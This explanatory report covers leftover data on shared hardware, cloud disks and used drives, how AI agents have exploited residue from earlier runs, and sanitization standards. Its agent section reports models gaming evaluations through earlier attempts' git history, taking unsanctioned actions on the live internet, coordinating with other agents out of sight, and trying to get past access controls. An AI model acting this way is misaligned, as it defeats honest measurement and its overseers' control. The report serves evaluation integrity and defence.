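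The server software also stores intermediate results on the GPU, in a KV cache, to avoid recomputing the whole conversation for every new word. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that if several tenants share a GPU and the software neither separates nor zeroes their parts of the cache, fragments of one tenant's prompt could be exposed to the next. Such a fault could affect even a model with text-only access. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but it recommends checking for it by putting unique marker strings into one tenant's conversations and scanning other tenants' output for them.

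## Field studies of rented chips, cloud storage and resold drives

Laboratory tests show how long a medium can hold old data. Whether the next user can read any of it depends on what the operator does between users. Field researchers check this by renting or buying used hardware. In several of the cases below, the operator had a working way to clear the hardware but had turned it off or never checked that it had worked.

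### Memory attached to rented chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the user configures. It contains many small logic blocks, and a configuration file sets what each block does and how the blocks are wired together. An ordinary processor works through a list of instructions, while an FPGA's user builds a circuit for one job, such as converting video or running a neural network. Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and other companies rent out FPGAs, usually to one customer at a time. The boards often have their own DRAM, and the operating system may not zero it as it does a server's main memory.

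Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, tested four machines in the Open Cloud Testbed, a public cloud for researchers. On these machines' FPGA boards, the memory controller is itself a circuit on the FPGA. The researchers wrote 4 gigabytes of known data to a board's memory and logged out. The testbed then cleared the FPGA's configuration, which removed the controller, so the memory was no longer refreshed. It also deleted the old virtual machine and set up a new one, which delayed the next login by an average of 17 minutes and 24 seconds (range 16:58 to 17:53).

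After the new login, about 86% of the bits still had their original values. Fewer than 1% of the 32-bit words were intact, because one wrong bit spoils a word. If each bit survives independently with probability 0.86, all 32 survive about 0.8% of the time, which is consistent with that result. By the same calculation, about 30% of eight-bit characters would be correct, so text would be mostly illegible. A photograph was still recognizable, though distorted and tinted purple.

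The 86% applies to cells that all started out charged, because the researchers first worked out which value each cell decays to and then stored the opposite. Ordinary data leaves roughly half the cells in their ground state, where they have little charge to lose, so it should come back with fewer errors. But only about 85% of the photograph's bits were unchanged, and the researchers don't explain why.

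These losses are far smaller than those in 3mdeb's bench tests, where most modules held nothing useful after three seconds. The main reason is probably that 3mdeb switched the machines off, whereas the testbed's reset stopped the refreshing but apparently left the memory chips powered. A powered chip can keep each cell's transistor firmly switched off, which would slow the leak of charge, but neither team tested this explanation. The modules also differed, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the temperature. 3mdeb's advice to wait two minutes applies only if the power is off.

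Reading the old data required an ordinary account on the testbed and the right to configure the FPGA, which amounts to direct device access. A model whose sandbox has no FPGA couldn't do it. The known fix is to overwrite the board's memory when a user leaves, and Amazon's F1 service, which rented out FPGAs, already did this. The standard software for AMD's and Intel's boards left this to the user. Zhang and colleagues also looked at four proposed systems for sharing FPGAs and found no mention of clearing this memory in any of them.

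Sharing one FPGA among several tenants could make the problem worse. The memory controller would have to stay in place for the remaining tenants, so it would keep refreshing the data of a tenant who had left. The researchers expect that a later tenant could then read all of it, but they didn't test this.

### Wear in the transistors

Overwriting memory doesn't undo physical wear. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that wear in a rented FPGA can reveal values an earlier user kept there. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time slows slightly, then partly recovers when the value changes. Holding a one wears it differently from holding a zero, so the time a signal takes to pass through the chip's wiring can indicate what the wiring used to hold.

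The researchers tested 64 wiring routes of four different lengths. They kept a random value on each for 200 hours, first on a new board in an oven at 60 °C and then on Amazon's F1 service. The table shows how much the timing had shifted by the end, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| Normal delay of the route | Shift on the new board | Shift on Amazon's board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ps | 1–2 ps | up to 0.2 ps |
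| 2,000 ps | 2–3 ps | up to 0.4 ps |
| 5,000 ps | 5–6 ps | up to 1 ps |
| 10,000 ps | 10–11 ps | up to 2 ps |

The effect was much weaker in the cloud, where the boards were probably several years old and nobody controlled the temperature. Routes that had held ones still moved in the opposite direction from those that had held zeros.

In that test the researchers took measurements throughout the 200 hours, which a later tenant couldn't do. In a more realistic test, they left random values on the routes of an F1 board for 200 hours without measuring anything. Then they set every route to zero and measured once an hour for 25 hours. The timing of routes that had held ones drifted away from the rest as their transistors recovered. The researchers conclude that a later tenant could recover an earlier tenant's data this way. They report the shifts in timing but not the overall share of bits they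 identified correctly, so it is hard to say how reliable the method would be against a real target.

The attack also requires the later tenant to get the same board, know exactly which routes carried the secret, and load a measuring circuit onto them. The secret must have stayed on those routes unchanged for a long time. Route length, measured as signal delay, matters too. The shortest route in the experiments had a delay of 1,000 picoseconds. The researchers examined OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, as a realistic target and found that most of the routes carrying its sensitive data have delays of only a few hundred picoseconds, although some reach almost 4,000.

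None of this applies to a model running ordinary code, because a program on a normal processor can't build a measuring circuit or choose which wires to test. An agent's data also changes too often to leave much of an imprint, as with the SRAM wear described earlier. Even an agent with an FPGA could at best learn fixed values, such as an encryption key, from a design whose layout it already knew.

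Amazon promised to scrub the "FPGA state" when a customer's rental ended. Drewes and colleagues say their method works even after that scrub, because erasing the configuration does not undo the wear. They suggest that customers regularly invert or move long-lived secrets and keep the routes that carry them short. A provider could also keep returned boards out of service for days or weeks while the transistors recover. The researchers notified Amazon in July 2022.

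### Cloud disks that nobody had cleared

Reading data that an earlier customer left on a cloud disk is much easier, because it takes only administrator rights inside a virtual machine.

In 2011, the security company Context Information Security looked for leftover data on virtual machines from four providers. It found fragments of customer databases and system information on machines from Rackspace and VPS.NET, while Amazon and GigeNET passed the test. Silicon UK's *"Dirty Disk" Vulnerability Threatens The Cloud* reported that Rackspace and VPS.NET had fixed the problem by the time Context published its results in April 2012. Silicon UK also reported that VPS.NET ran on software used by more than 250 providers, so the fault may have affected others too.

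Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws* explains that the data remained because the two providers didn't automatically delete it when a customer left. Computerwoche's *Some cloud providers have "dirty disks"* reports that the remnants were scattered at random and that, according to Context, nobody could have used them to target a particular customer. A model on such a machine would have been more likely to find other customers' data than anything from its own earlier runs.

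The simplest fix was to overwrite the space with zeros. Rackspace worked with Context for more than a year, then announced that it wiped disk space whenever the space passed from one customer to another. Computerwoche reported that Rackspace knew of no customer whose data had been stolen.

DigitalOcean, another cloud company, had to fix this problem twice in one year. After the first fix, in April 2013, Elliott wrote in *DigitalOcean resolved LVM data issue* that all new virtual servers now started with a blank disk and that fewer than 3% of servers had been at risk. But wiping disks slowed the service down as it grew, so the company made wiping optional and then turned it off by default, without emailing the customers who managed their servers through its programming interface.

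In December 2013 Jeffrey Paul, a researcher in Berlin, recovered another DigitalOcean customer's web server logs from the day before, according to VentureBeat's *IaaS provider DigitalOcean finds itself back in security trouble*. In its post *Transparency regarding data security*, DigitalOcean at first denied that data had leaked between accounts, arguing that customers could have chosen to wipe their disks. Two days later it updated the post to admit that its decision to stop wiping disks by default had been "absolutely a mistake". VentureBeat's *DigitalOcean fixes security issue for its cloud* confirms that the company made wiping the default again.

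Apache Libcloud, a software library for managing servers at many cloud companies, did not send DigitalOcean the optional request to wipe data, so its users unknowingly left their data exposed. The library's developers fixed this in version 0.13.3.

DigitalOcean also changed the layout of the affected disks so that any block the new server hadn't written to would read as zero. This protects customers even when someone forgets to wipe a disk or turns wiping off to save time. The *Object Reuse Guide* allows the same approach.

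Wiping can fail even when it is turned on. OpenStack's *OSSA-2013-021* (2013), a security advisory for widely used open-source cloud software, warned that one storage driver might not clear deleted snapshots although it was set to delete them securely. Other tenants' servers could then have received the data. A patch fixed the driver, and the advisory doesn't mention any tenant reading another's data.

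*Detection of Cross-Instance Cloud Data Remanence via Sector-Level Differential Analysis* (2019), a later dissertation, looks for remnants without relying on recognizable names or files. It compares the free disk space of new virtual machines, at Amazon and in a university's cloud, with files from the providers' other templates, the standard disk images from which they create machines. It reports matches in both clouds and calls them definitive proof that data had passed between machines.

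That conclusion may be too strong. The matching files came from the providers' own templates, and the dissertation doesn't trace any of the remnants to a particular customer. If a provider built one template on a disk that had held another, every machine made from the new template would start with the same old fragments. But the free space differed between machines made from the same template, which a shared template wouldn't explain. Some fragments matched nothing, and these might have been customers' data or come from templates that weren't in the comparison.

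Amazon now promises in its documentation that it overwrites deleted disks before reuse. Context's small 2011 test is independent evidence in Amazon's favour, though it is old, and the dissertation's findings are harder to reconcile with the promise. An operator can check part of the promise by reading a new disk before first use. If the disk is supposed to be blank, any nonzero data needs an explanation.

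### Surveys of second-hand drives

Someone selling a used drive, like an operator resetting a machine, has to clear the storage before the next user gets it. In 2003, MIT graduate students Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published the first broad survey of how well sellers do this. They bought 158 used hard drives, of which 129 worked. Pope (2003), in *'Sanitized' hard drives prove data trove*, reported that 69 of the working drives (53%) had recoverable files and 49 (38%) had significant personal information.

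Only 12 of the drives had been properly sanitized, and the owners of 28 had made little or no attempt to erase anything, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*. One of the 28 had apparently come from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions.

Many owners had relied on formatting to erase their drives. The Windows format command of the time checked that each block could be read but didn't overwrite it. CBS News reported that 19 of 51 reformatted drives still contained data. In *Remembrance of Data Passed*, Garfinkel (2004) found that formatting a 10-gigabyte drive wrote to 0.11% of its sectors. Recovering data from the rest took a computer connected to the drive and software to read its blocks, but no work on the hardware.

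Garfinkel later enlarged the sample to 235 drives, 176 of them readable. He meant to buy no more than 20 from any one seller, but his figures show that at least two supplied more. One seller supplied 8 of the 11 drives that contained only zeros, and another supplied 18 of the 22 with a clean format. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which shops and auctions he used.

Garfinkel also traced some drives back to their former owners to find out what had gone wrong. A large electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing its disks, but its staff had apparently just formatted them. The bank that owned the cash machine had hired a contractor, which had hired a subcontractor. Both the bank and the contractor assumed somebody would sanitize the disks, but the contract didn't say who or how. Garfinkel lists the lack of verification among the main causes. An AI developer that rents machines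 through an intermediary could easily make the same assumption.

Later surveys have found leftover data on between about a quarter and nearly all of the devices. These figures are a selection from a list that Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues compiled in *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (2024).

| Year | Devices | Country | Sample | With leftover data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
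| 2006 | Hard disks | UK, US, Australia, Germany | 317 | 130 (41%) |
| 2009 | Hard disks | The same four and France | 346 | 163 (47%) |
| 2014–15 | Memory cards | Australia | 268 | 255 (95%) |
| 2016 | Hard disks | UK | 110 | 43 (39%) |
| 2016 | USB drives | Australia | 272 | 248 (91%) |
| 2020 | USB drives | UK | 122 | 68 (56%) |
| 2023 | Phones auctioned by police | US | 228 | 61 (27%) |

Part of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. The UK's data protection regulator had a security firm examine 200 second-hand hard drives from online auctions and trade fairs. ITPro's *ICO sounds alarm over second-hand hard drives* reports that 11% held personal data. Cluley's *11% of second hand hard drives contain personal information, study reveals* adds that another 37% held non-personal information and only 38% had been wiped. The share of drives with leftover information is therefore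 11% or 48%, depending on whether non-personal information counts. The higher figure is more relevant to a sandbox, because a log or a test script can reveal a lot about an earlier run without naming anyone.

Another reason for caution is that some surveys come from companies that benefit if people worry about old drives. Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives* (2016) reported that Blancco, which sells drive-erasing software, recovered data from 78% of 200 used drives bought in the United States. In a later survey by Blancco and the data recovery company Ontrack, the figure was 42% of 159 drives from four countries, according to Ontrack's *42% of used drives sold online are holding sensitive data*. The finds included scanned passports and 5 gigabytes of a travel company's archived email (Resource Recycling, 2019). Still, both companies' results fall within the range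 of the academic surveys.

University of Hertfordshire researchers bought 100 used USB drives in the US and 100 in the UK, and found earlier users' data on 68% of the US drives and 67% of the UK drives. According to TechRepublic's *How to wipe your USB drive before throwing it away*, they could identify the previous owner of only about a fifth of the drives.

All these samples leave out organizations that shred their drives or never sell them, and those organizations are likely to be more careful. The surveys therefore probably overstate how often businesses fail to clear a disk. They are also weak evidence about data centers, where software may reset thousands of disks a day. An automated reset tends to work every time or fail every time, so its failures don't follow the same pattern as those of a person who forgets a step when selling an old laptop.

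Leftover data also does no harm unless someone looks for it. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues surveyed 46 people who had bought second-hand storage on a Swiss website. About 70% had formatted the device, nearly a third hadn't checked it for data, and none had used forensic tools. The sample is small, and buyers with bad intentions are unlikely to have admitted them. An agent might well be more thorough than these buyers, because reading through a disk takes it little effort, but it would first need access to the disk's free blocks.

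### Old data on new flash drives

A USB drive sold as new can contain someone else's data, because recyclers, notably in China, remove memory chips from discarded electronics and resell them, and some end up in new drives. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025), a study first presented in 2021, examined 614 USB drives sold as new. Most cost between $2 and $4. The researchers chose the cheapest drives they could find because they expected those to contain the most recycled chips.

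The researchers recovered user data from 75 drives, or 12%. The pictures on two of these seemed to come from a test just before shipping, so they attributed only the data on the other 73 to recycling. The files showed that many of the chips had come from Android phones, smart TVs, printers or voice recorders. One drive contained more than 10,000 images, most of them private, and another contained a recording of a private conversation.

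The researchers copied each drive through its normal connection and searched the copy with file recovery software. They opened the cases only to look for signs of earlier use. Because the drives returned the old data through that connection, any program with direct device access could have read it. In the flash experiments, researchers could reach the stale copies only by reading the chips directly.

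In a larger study, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, much the same team (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025) found leftover data on 76 of 1,211 cheap drives, or 6%, and no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive ones. The nearly identical count of drives with leftover data suggests that the larger sample includes the original 614 drives. If so, the other 597 added only one case.

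The finds in the first study were concentrated among three suppliers, which makes the halving of the rate less surprising. Drives from one batch tend to share a history, so hundreds of drives from a few suppliers provide much less evidence than the same number from hundreds of suppliers. This also limits what can be concluded from the lack of finds among the 435 expensive drives. If those drives were independent, the result would suggest a true rate below about 0.7%, but the sample could have missed a supplier whose drives still hold data.

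An operator who buys server drives from an established maker therefore has little reason to expect recycled chips. The finding matters more for deciding whose files are on a drive, because a suspect can now plausibly claim in court that the files were already there when they bought it. Similarly, a model that found old photographs on a cheap drive would have little basis for connecting them with its operator or an earlier run. Erasing a new drive before first use, and then reading it back, removes this uncertainty for any data that software can reach.

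## Reports of AI agents using what other runs left behind

AI agents have already used things that other runs left behind. In the published cases, these were logical leftovers, such as a software project's history or accounts on a public website. They were intact, and the agents could easily reach and use them with only ordinary software.

### Earlier attempts in a project's history

The clearest case is in Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In a single sentence, the company reports that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the git history from previous attempts. Git is a program that saves versions of a software project, so this was the code-repository channel from Takashita's inventory.

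All five conditions for learning from residue seem to have held. The history lasted from one attempt to the next, Claude had permission to read it, and the text was undamaged. It also came from attempts at the same tests, so it was easy to interpret and useful enough to give Claude an advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks this affected or how much the scores rose. Its remedy is to start every attempt from a clean environment, which also prevents leftover files or a full disk from making several attempts fail for the same reason.

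In a similar case, the *ResearchGym* agent came across folders from what it took to be a previous run. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that agents can benefit from what earlier attempts produced, but it relies on Anthropic's article and describes no new incident. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, found that agents in its tests took answers from the public web and from the history of the projects they were working on. As in SWE-Bench-Pro, that history came from the projects' own developers, so it wasn't residue of an earlier run. Cursor now removes the history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring.

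### Accounts and messages on a public website

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a much more detailed account in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine with open internet access. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

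In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and artefacts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI says no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but the accounts were on GitHub's computers, where resetting or destroying a virtual machine has no effect. Takashita's inventory also includes changes to external services such as GitHub. The later agents needed only internet access and the ability to run ordinary code. The messages were deliberate, so they needed little interpretation.

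It isn't clear how much of this was residue in the strict sense. AISI says the agents were tested simultaneously, but also that "subsequent" agents used the accounts. Some runs may therefore have overlapped, in which case the agents were communicating with a live run instead of reading what a finished one had left.

The carry-over also makes the numbers harder to interpret. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. But those nine runs weren't independent. AISI says the 19 actions mainly came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If some later agents misbehaved partly because they found that agent's accounts, then 21% overstates how often Mythos 5 would do so from a fresh start.

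Difficult tasks may encourage agents to look for such help. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. AISI is also adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to this type of test, and will no longer grant internet access by default.

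### Leftover answers in training sandboxes

Agents have also searched for leftovers inside their sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. Much of the work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. An agent that finds a leftover answer can earn the reward without solving the task, so training could teach it to look for more.

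Agents on this platform searched the platform's own files and logs for leftover answers. Huang and colleagues don't report how many agents did this, how often they succeeded, or whether the answers came from an earlier run or from the preparation of the task. Their account is good evidence that agents look for leftover data, but weaker evidence that they find any.

DeepSeek responded with access controls that keep an agent's programs away from the platform's logs, even if the agent is an administrator inside its sandbox. One agent then tried to get around the controls and corrupted the file system, which forced the file system to shut down. The agent was trying to read intact files that were off limits, not deleted ones. Still, of all these incidents, this one came closest to tampering with storage below the level of ordinary files.

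A second fix deals with leftovers from building the tasks. DeepSeek has agents prepare many of the environments that other agents work in. A snapshot of the builder's disk can become the starting point for many later runs, so a reference answer left on the disk would appear in every copy, even after a reset. To prevent this, DeepSeek removes leftover data before saving the snapshot and gives builders and later agents separate accounts.

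Operators also have reasons to reuse containers instead of creating new ones. DeepSeek runs short tasks in reused containers with "best-effort cleanup" after each task, so the cleanup isn't guaranteed to succeed. Some of these containers share a GPU, so the earlier questions about who clears GPU memory apply to them. Huang and colleagues don't describe any leak through them.

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing even more, so that training agents to operate websites and desktop programs takes fewer computing resources. The sandboxes share running programs, and each has a private copy of only the data that can change, such as databases and browser profiles. A reset replaces that private data while the shared programs keep running. This reduced memory use per sandbox by a factor of 9.2 compared with ordinary containers.

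The risk is the same as with any long-lived service that handles several runs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the system separates runs only if it covers every resource a task can change. Agents performed about as well as in ordinary containers, or better. This is reassuring about the software but doesn't rule out a leak, because a useful leftover would also raise the score.

### A reset that comes too early

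A reset can fail even if it restores everything, because an earlier run may have started something that finishes later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) demonstrated this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* by replaying fixed sequences of actions without an AI model. In each of 200 pairs of runs, run A asked a small local service to store a value, and run B then started with fresh task data. The service carried out A's request after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. B failed if A's value had replaced B's own starting value in the service by the time the researchers scored the run.

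| Arrangement | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service's data | 150 of 200 |
| Each run has separate data in the service | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset between A and B | 0 of 200 |
| A stores nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

A changed B's result in every pair with a delay. With no delay, A's value arrived first and B's setup overwrote it. Three of the four delays were longer than zero, so the 75% figure follows from the design and doesn't estimate how often this happens in real tests.

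The experiment shows that a reset has to wait for pending requests to finish, restore the starting value and then check it, as the verified reset did. Without the wait, A's late request could have changed the value again just after the reset restored it. For an agent with real tools, the late change could come from a scheduled job or an upload still in progress.

Casheekar and Tangirala then checked whether the developers of ten public agent tests had documented these points. They counted a safeguard as explicit only if a public source stated the rule and what it covered.

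| Safeguard | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or deliberate retention of data | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence that runs are separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling of unfinished work | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Most developers explain how they reset the environment, but few show that the reset covers everything that could connect two runs. SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentCanary were the three tests with explicit evidence of separation between runs. The researchers chose the ten tests to cover different ways effects can outlast a run, and only one person classified them, so the proportions may not hold for agent tests in general. Some developers may also have safeguards they haven't described publicly.

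An agent can look more reliable than it is if later runs can use what earlier runs left behind. Some tests report the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of passing three attempts in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). If the second and third attempts could always copy a successful first one, the chance would be 75%, even though the agent was no better at the task.

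### What agents learned about tasks, graders and operators

The leftovers in these cases mostly helped with the task itself. Claude could see previous attempts, and the agents in AISI's test got accounts they could use. None of the leftovers both clearly came from a finished run and revealed how a grader worked.

Agents have learned about graders in other ways. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that records what an agent's programs do, including the files they open. Among runs that passed all their tests, 7% had read the grading files. Such files are normally part of the current test's setup, so they aren't residue. METR, an outside evaluator, describes the largest case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated on an unsanctioned message board, often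 about how the test would score them.

An agent can also learn a lot about its operator without recovering anything deleted. In a separate exercise, AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about its own sandbox, where the researchers had blocked most outside network access. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research activity. References to the institute appeared in the sandbox's live network settings and security certificates. The timeline may have drawn on intact records of earlier work. Because the researchers had asked the agent to investigate, the result doesn't show how likely it would be to look unprompted.

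Ordinary agent software can leave much more personal material. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of the files OpenClaw stores on a computer. These include login details for AI services, a file about the user, a curated memory file and daily memory logs. Human investigators did this study, but an agent that received the same folder in its next run could also read those files, and would learn who its user was and what it had done in earlier runs.

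How much remains depends on the software. Another agent system in the same study kept its conversations only in main memory. An operator can't assume that a reset designed for one system will delete another's files.

### Why the lack of reports about deleted data is weak evidence

None of these accounts describes a model recovering deleted data from DRAM, a flash drive or a disk. In LeftoverLocals, the language model was the target of a program that people had written. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that recovery is rare.

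One reason is that agents may have had few opportunities. None of these sources gives the number of runs that had the necessary access to uncleared storage from an earlier run. If most sandboxes give their agents only ordinary access, even a million uneventful runs are very weak evidence about an agent with more access.

Operators could also miss a real recovery. *AgentSpy* points out that an agent's usual record contains only "what the agent reports about itself". Its more detailed recordings showed unrelated activity in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests, so a good final result doesn't mean that an agent did only what its task required. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because the information is spread across the test, the surrounding software and the company that provides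 the model. Even with a complete record, a reviewer might not realize that a fragment of old text among thousands of lines of output came from an earlier run.

AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. An agent that read old data from its own virtual disk wouldn't cause such traffic. AISI's monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran, and the institute is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

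Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic described its case in one sentence, and DeepSeek gave no figures for how often its agents searched for answers. A company that found an agent reading deleted files could fix the reset without reporting it.

A rough calculation shows how much these gaps matter. If *N* independent runs had the necessary access, and there was a chance *d* that any recovery would be noticed and published, then the absence of reports would rule out, with about 95% confidence, a recovery rate above

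3 / (*N* × *d*)

If 1,000 runs had such access and each recovery had a 1-in-20 chance of becoming public, the formula gives 3 / (1,000 × 0.05), or 6%. Agents could have recovered deleted data in dozens of those runs without anyone outside the company hearing about it. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

Still, the lack of reports of agents recovering deleted data is some evidence that it doesn't happen often. The agents in these incidents looked for shortcuts in many places, and DeepSeek's engineers examined misbehaviour on a very large platform. If agents there had often recovered deleted data, the engineers would probably have noticed and mentioned it, though they might have missed a few isolated cases.

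A deliberate test would provide much better evidence than waiting for incidents. Researchers could leave harmless, recognizable data on a test machine, reset it, and record at the system level whether a later agent reads the data. For a negative result to be informative, they would need to report the agent's access level and the number of runs.

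## Which sanitization practices remove which traces

The main US federal guidance on clearing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025). It defines sanitization relative to "a given level of effort", so a method may count as sanitization against an ordinary program but not against a well-equipped laboratory.

### What the standards cover

Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who wrote the guidance, released a draft two months before the final version. It describes three methods:

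- Clear replaces or removes the data at every address a user can reach. It protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but leaves the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy gives the same protection as purge and leaves the medium unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

Clear is the weakest of the three methods, but it is usually enough against a sandboxed model, which can access a drive only through the drive's interface. Purge is necessary when the drive leaves the operator's control or when someone might alter its firmware.

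The new draft drops almost all of the 2014 version's instructions for particular kinds of media, except those for cryptographic erase. It instead refers readers to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or another standard their organization has approved. Most of the guidance is now about running a sanitization program, with policies, assigned responsibilities and records. The draft also advises against overwriting hard disks many times, a practice that had reached 39 passes, because it achieves very little.

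IEEE 2883 appeared in 2022. Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, explains that the industry wanted a separate document because NVMe drives had gained their own sanitize command since the older guidance came out, and because IEEE can revise a standard within a year, while ISO/IEC documents generally stay in force for about ten years.

Hatfield, who edited the standard, distinguishes two kinds of overwriting. A simple overwrite covers only the logical addresses, so physical copies can remain. A sanitize overwrite is a special drive command that also covers the physical locations, including spare capacity. Hatfield's list of things that don't count as sanitization includes deleting files, TRIM and switching a device off.

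These sanitization rules were written for storage media that an organization wants to reuse or discard, not for the reset between two runs. The NIST draft advises most organizations to concentrate on media that keep their contents without power, which leaves out the main memory of a server that stays on between runs. The rules also don't cover a log in a shared folder, because the operator is keeping it on purpose.

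The closest case in the draft is a data-center drive shared by several customers. When one customer replaces another, the provider may sanitize only the departing customer's share. The draft allows this partly because the provider keeps the drive and customers can use only its interface commands, as in most sandboxes. The draft still treats sanitizing the whole drive as preferable where possible, because data may have ended up elsewhere, such as in blocks the drive has replaced as faulty.

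IEEE 2883 also doesn't cover cloud storage, according to Hatfield, and IEEE (2022) describes a separate project on virtualized and cloud storage shared by several tenants. A companion to the standard, IEEE (2025), again deals with media before "reuse, resale, or disposal".

### Cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase can clear a large drive in less than a second, because it destroys a short key instead of the data. On a drive with built-in encryption, it works like this:

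1. The drive generates a random encryption key.
2. It encrypts everything with this key before writing it to the flash chips or disk, and decrypts it again when the computer reads it.
3. Many drives also encrypt the key itself with a second one, called a wrapping key.
4. To erase the data, the drive destroys the encryption key or the wrapping key, and uses a new key from then on.
5. The old data stays where it was, but nobody can decrypt it.

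The method also covers a flash drive's stale pages, because the drive encrypted them with the same key.

The first of three conditions for cryptographic erase is that the drive encrypted all the data before storing it. If someone turned encryption on later, unencrypted copies may remain in the spare capacity, and destroying the key leaves them readable. The NIST draft rules out relying on cryptographic erase in that case, or if nobody knows whether encryption was turned on later.

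Second, the key has to be strong. Hatfield gives a minimum of 128 bits for both the algorithm's strength and the key's entropy (randomness), and the lower of the two determines the protection. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, trying them all would take about a second, even if each key were 256 bits long.

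Third, every copy of the key must be destroyed, including any in a backup or with an administrator who keeps spare keys. Encryption software on the computer often stores its keys in the file system, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

The draft includes a sample statement that a drive maker might publish. The hypothetical drive it describes keeps its device logs after the erase. If the drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that spot and can then report success. A buyer who saw only the success message wouldn't know about the retained logs or the defect.

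### Failures of self-encrypting drives

In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of solid-state drives from three manufacturers that together made about 60% of those sold between 2014 and 2018. On many models, they could recover all the data without the password or any other secret. They assumed the attacker had physical control of a drive that was switched off.

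A properly designed drive needs the password to derive the encryption key. Researchers have described a faulty design in which the drive stores everything needed to obtain the key, and the password only controls access. Anyone who can bypass the firmware's check then doesn't need the password. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, made the problem worse by relying entirely on the drive's own encryption when the drive offered it.

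These failures mostly concern locking a drive rather than erasing it. If a drive has really destroyed its encryption key, bypassing the password check recovers no data. But an operator who only locks the old data before the next run is relying on the password check that failed.

Some of the pitfalls Meijer and van Gastel list could also undermine an erase. Wear levelling, which spreads writes over the flash chips, can leave an old copy of the key in a stale page. Weak randomness can make the key guessable. A careless design might also use one key for the whole disk on a drive that is supposed to have a separate key for each section. Replacing the key then couldn't erase one run's section without affecting the others.

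According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released firmware updates for all its affected drives and Samsung did so for two portable models, but Samsung recommended software encryption for its EVO drives. CERT/CC also published Seagate's statement that its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these threats. The study is a good reason not to rely on a manufacturer's claims about its encryption, though it doesn't show how common such faults are in current server drives.

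### Clearing main memory

Ordinary Linux servers zero memory before handing it to another program, which protects the old contents from programs with ordinary access. Zeroing memory on release as well has a measured slowdown of about 1% to 8%, which seems acceptable where an agent might gain administrator rights over the host. Neither practice clears the memory of a service that stays up from one run to the next.

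An operator can also wipe memory when the machine shuts down. In 2025, 3mdeb tested a program for this, ram-wipe, for Kicksecure, the project that develops it. After an orderly restart of an emulated computer with about 4 gigabytes of memory, the engineers found no trace of the disk encryption keys they were looking for. About 6% of the memory they examined still contained nonzero data, including memory that the kernel and some running programs had used. The software can't overwrite those areas while they are in use.

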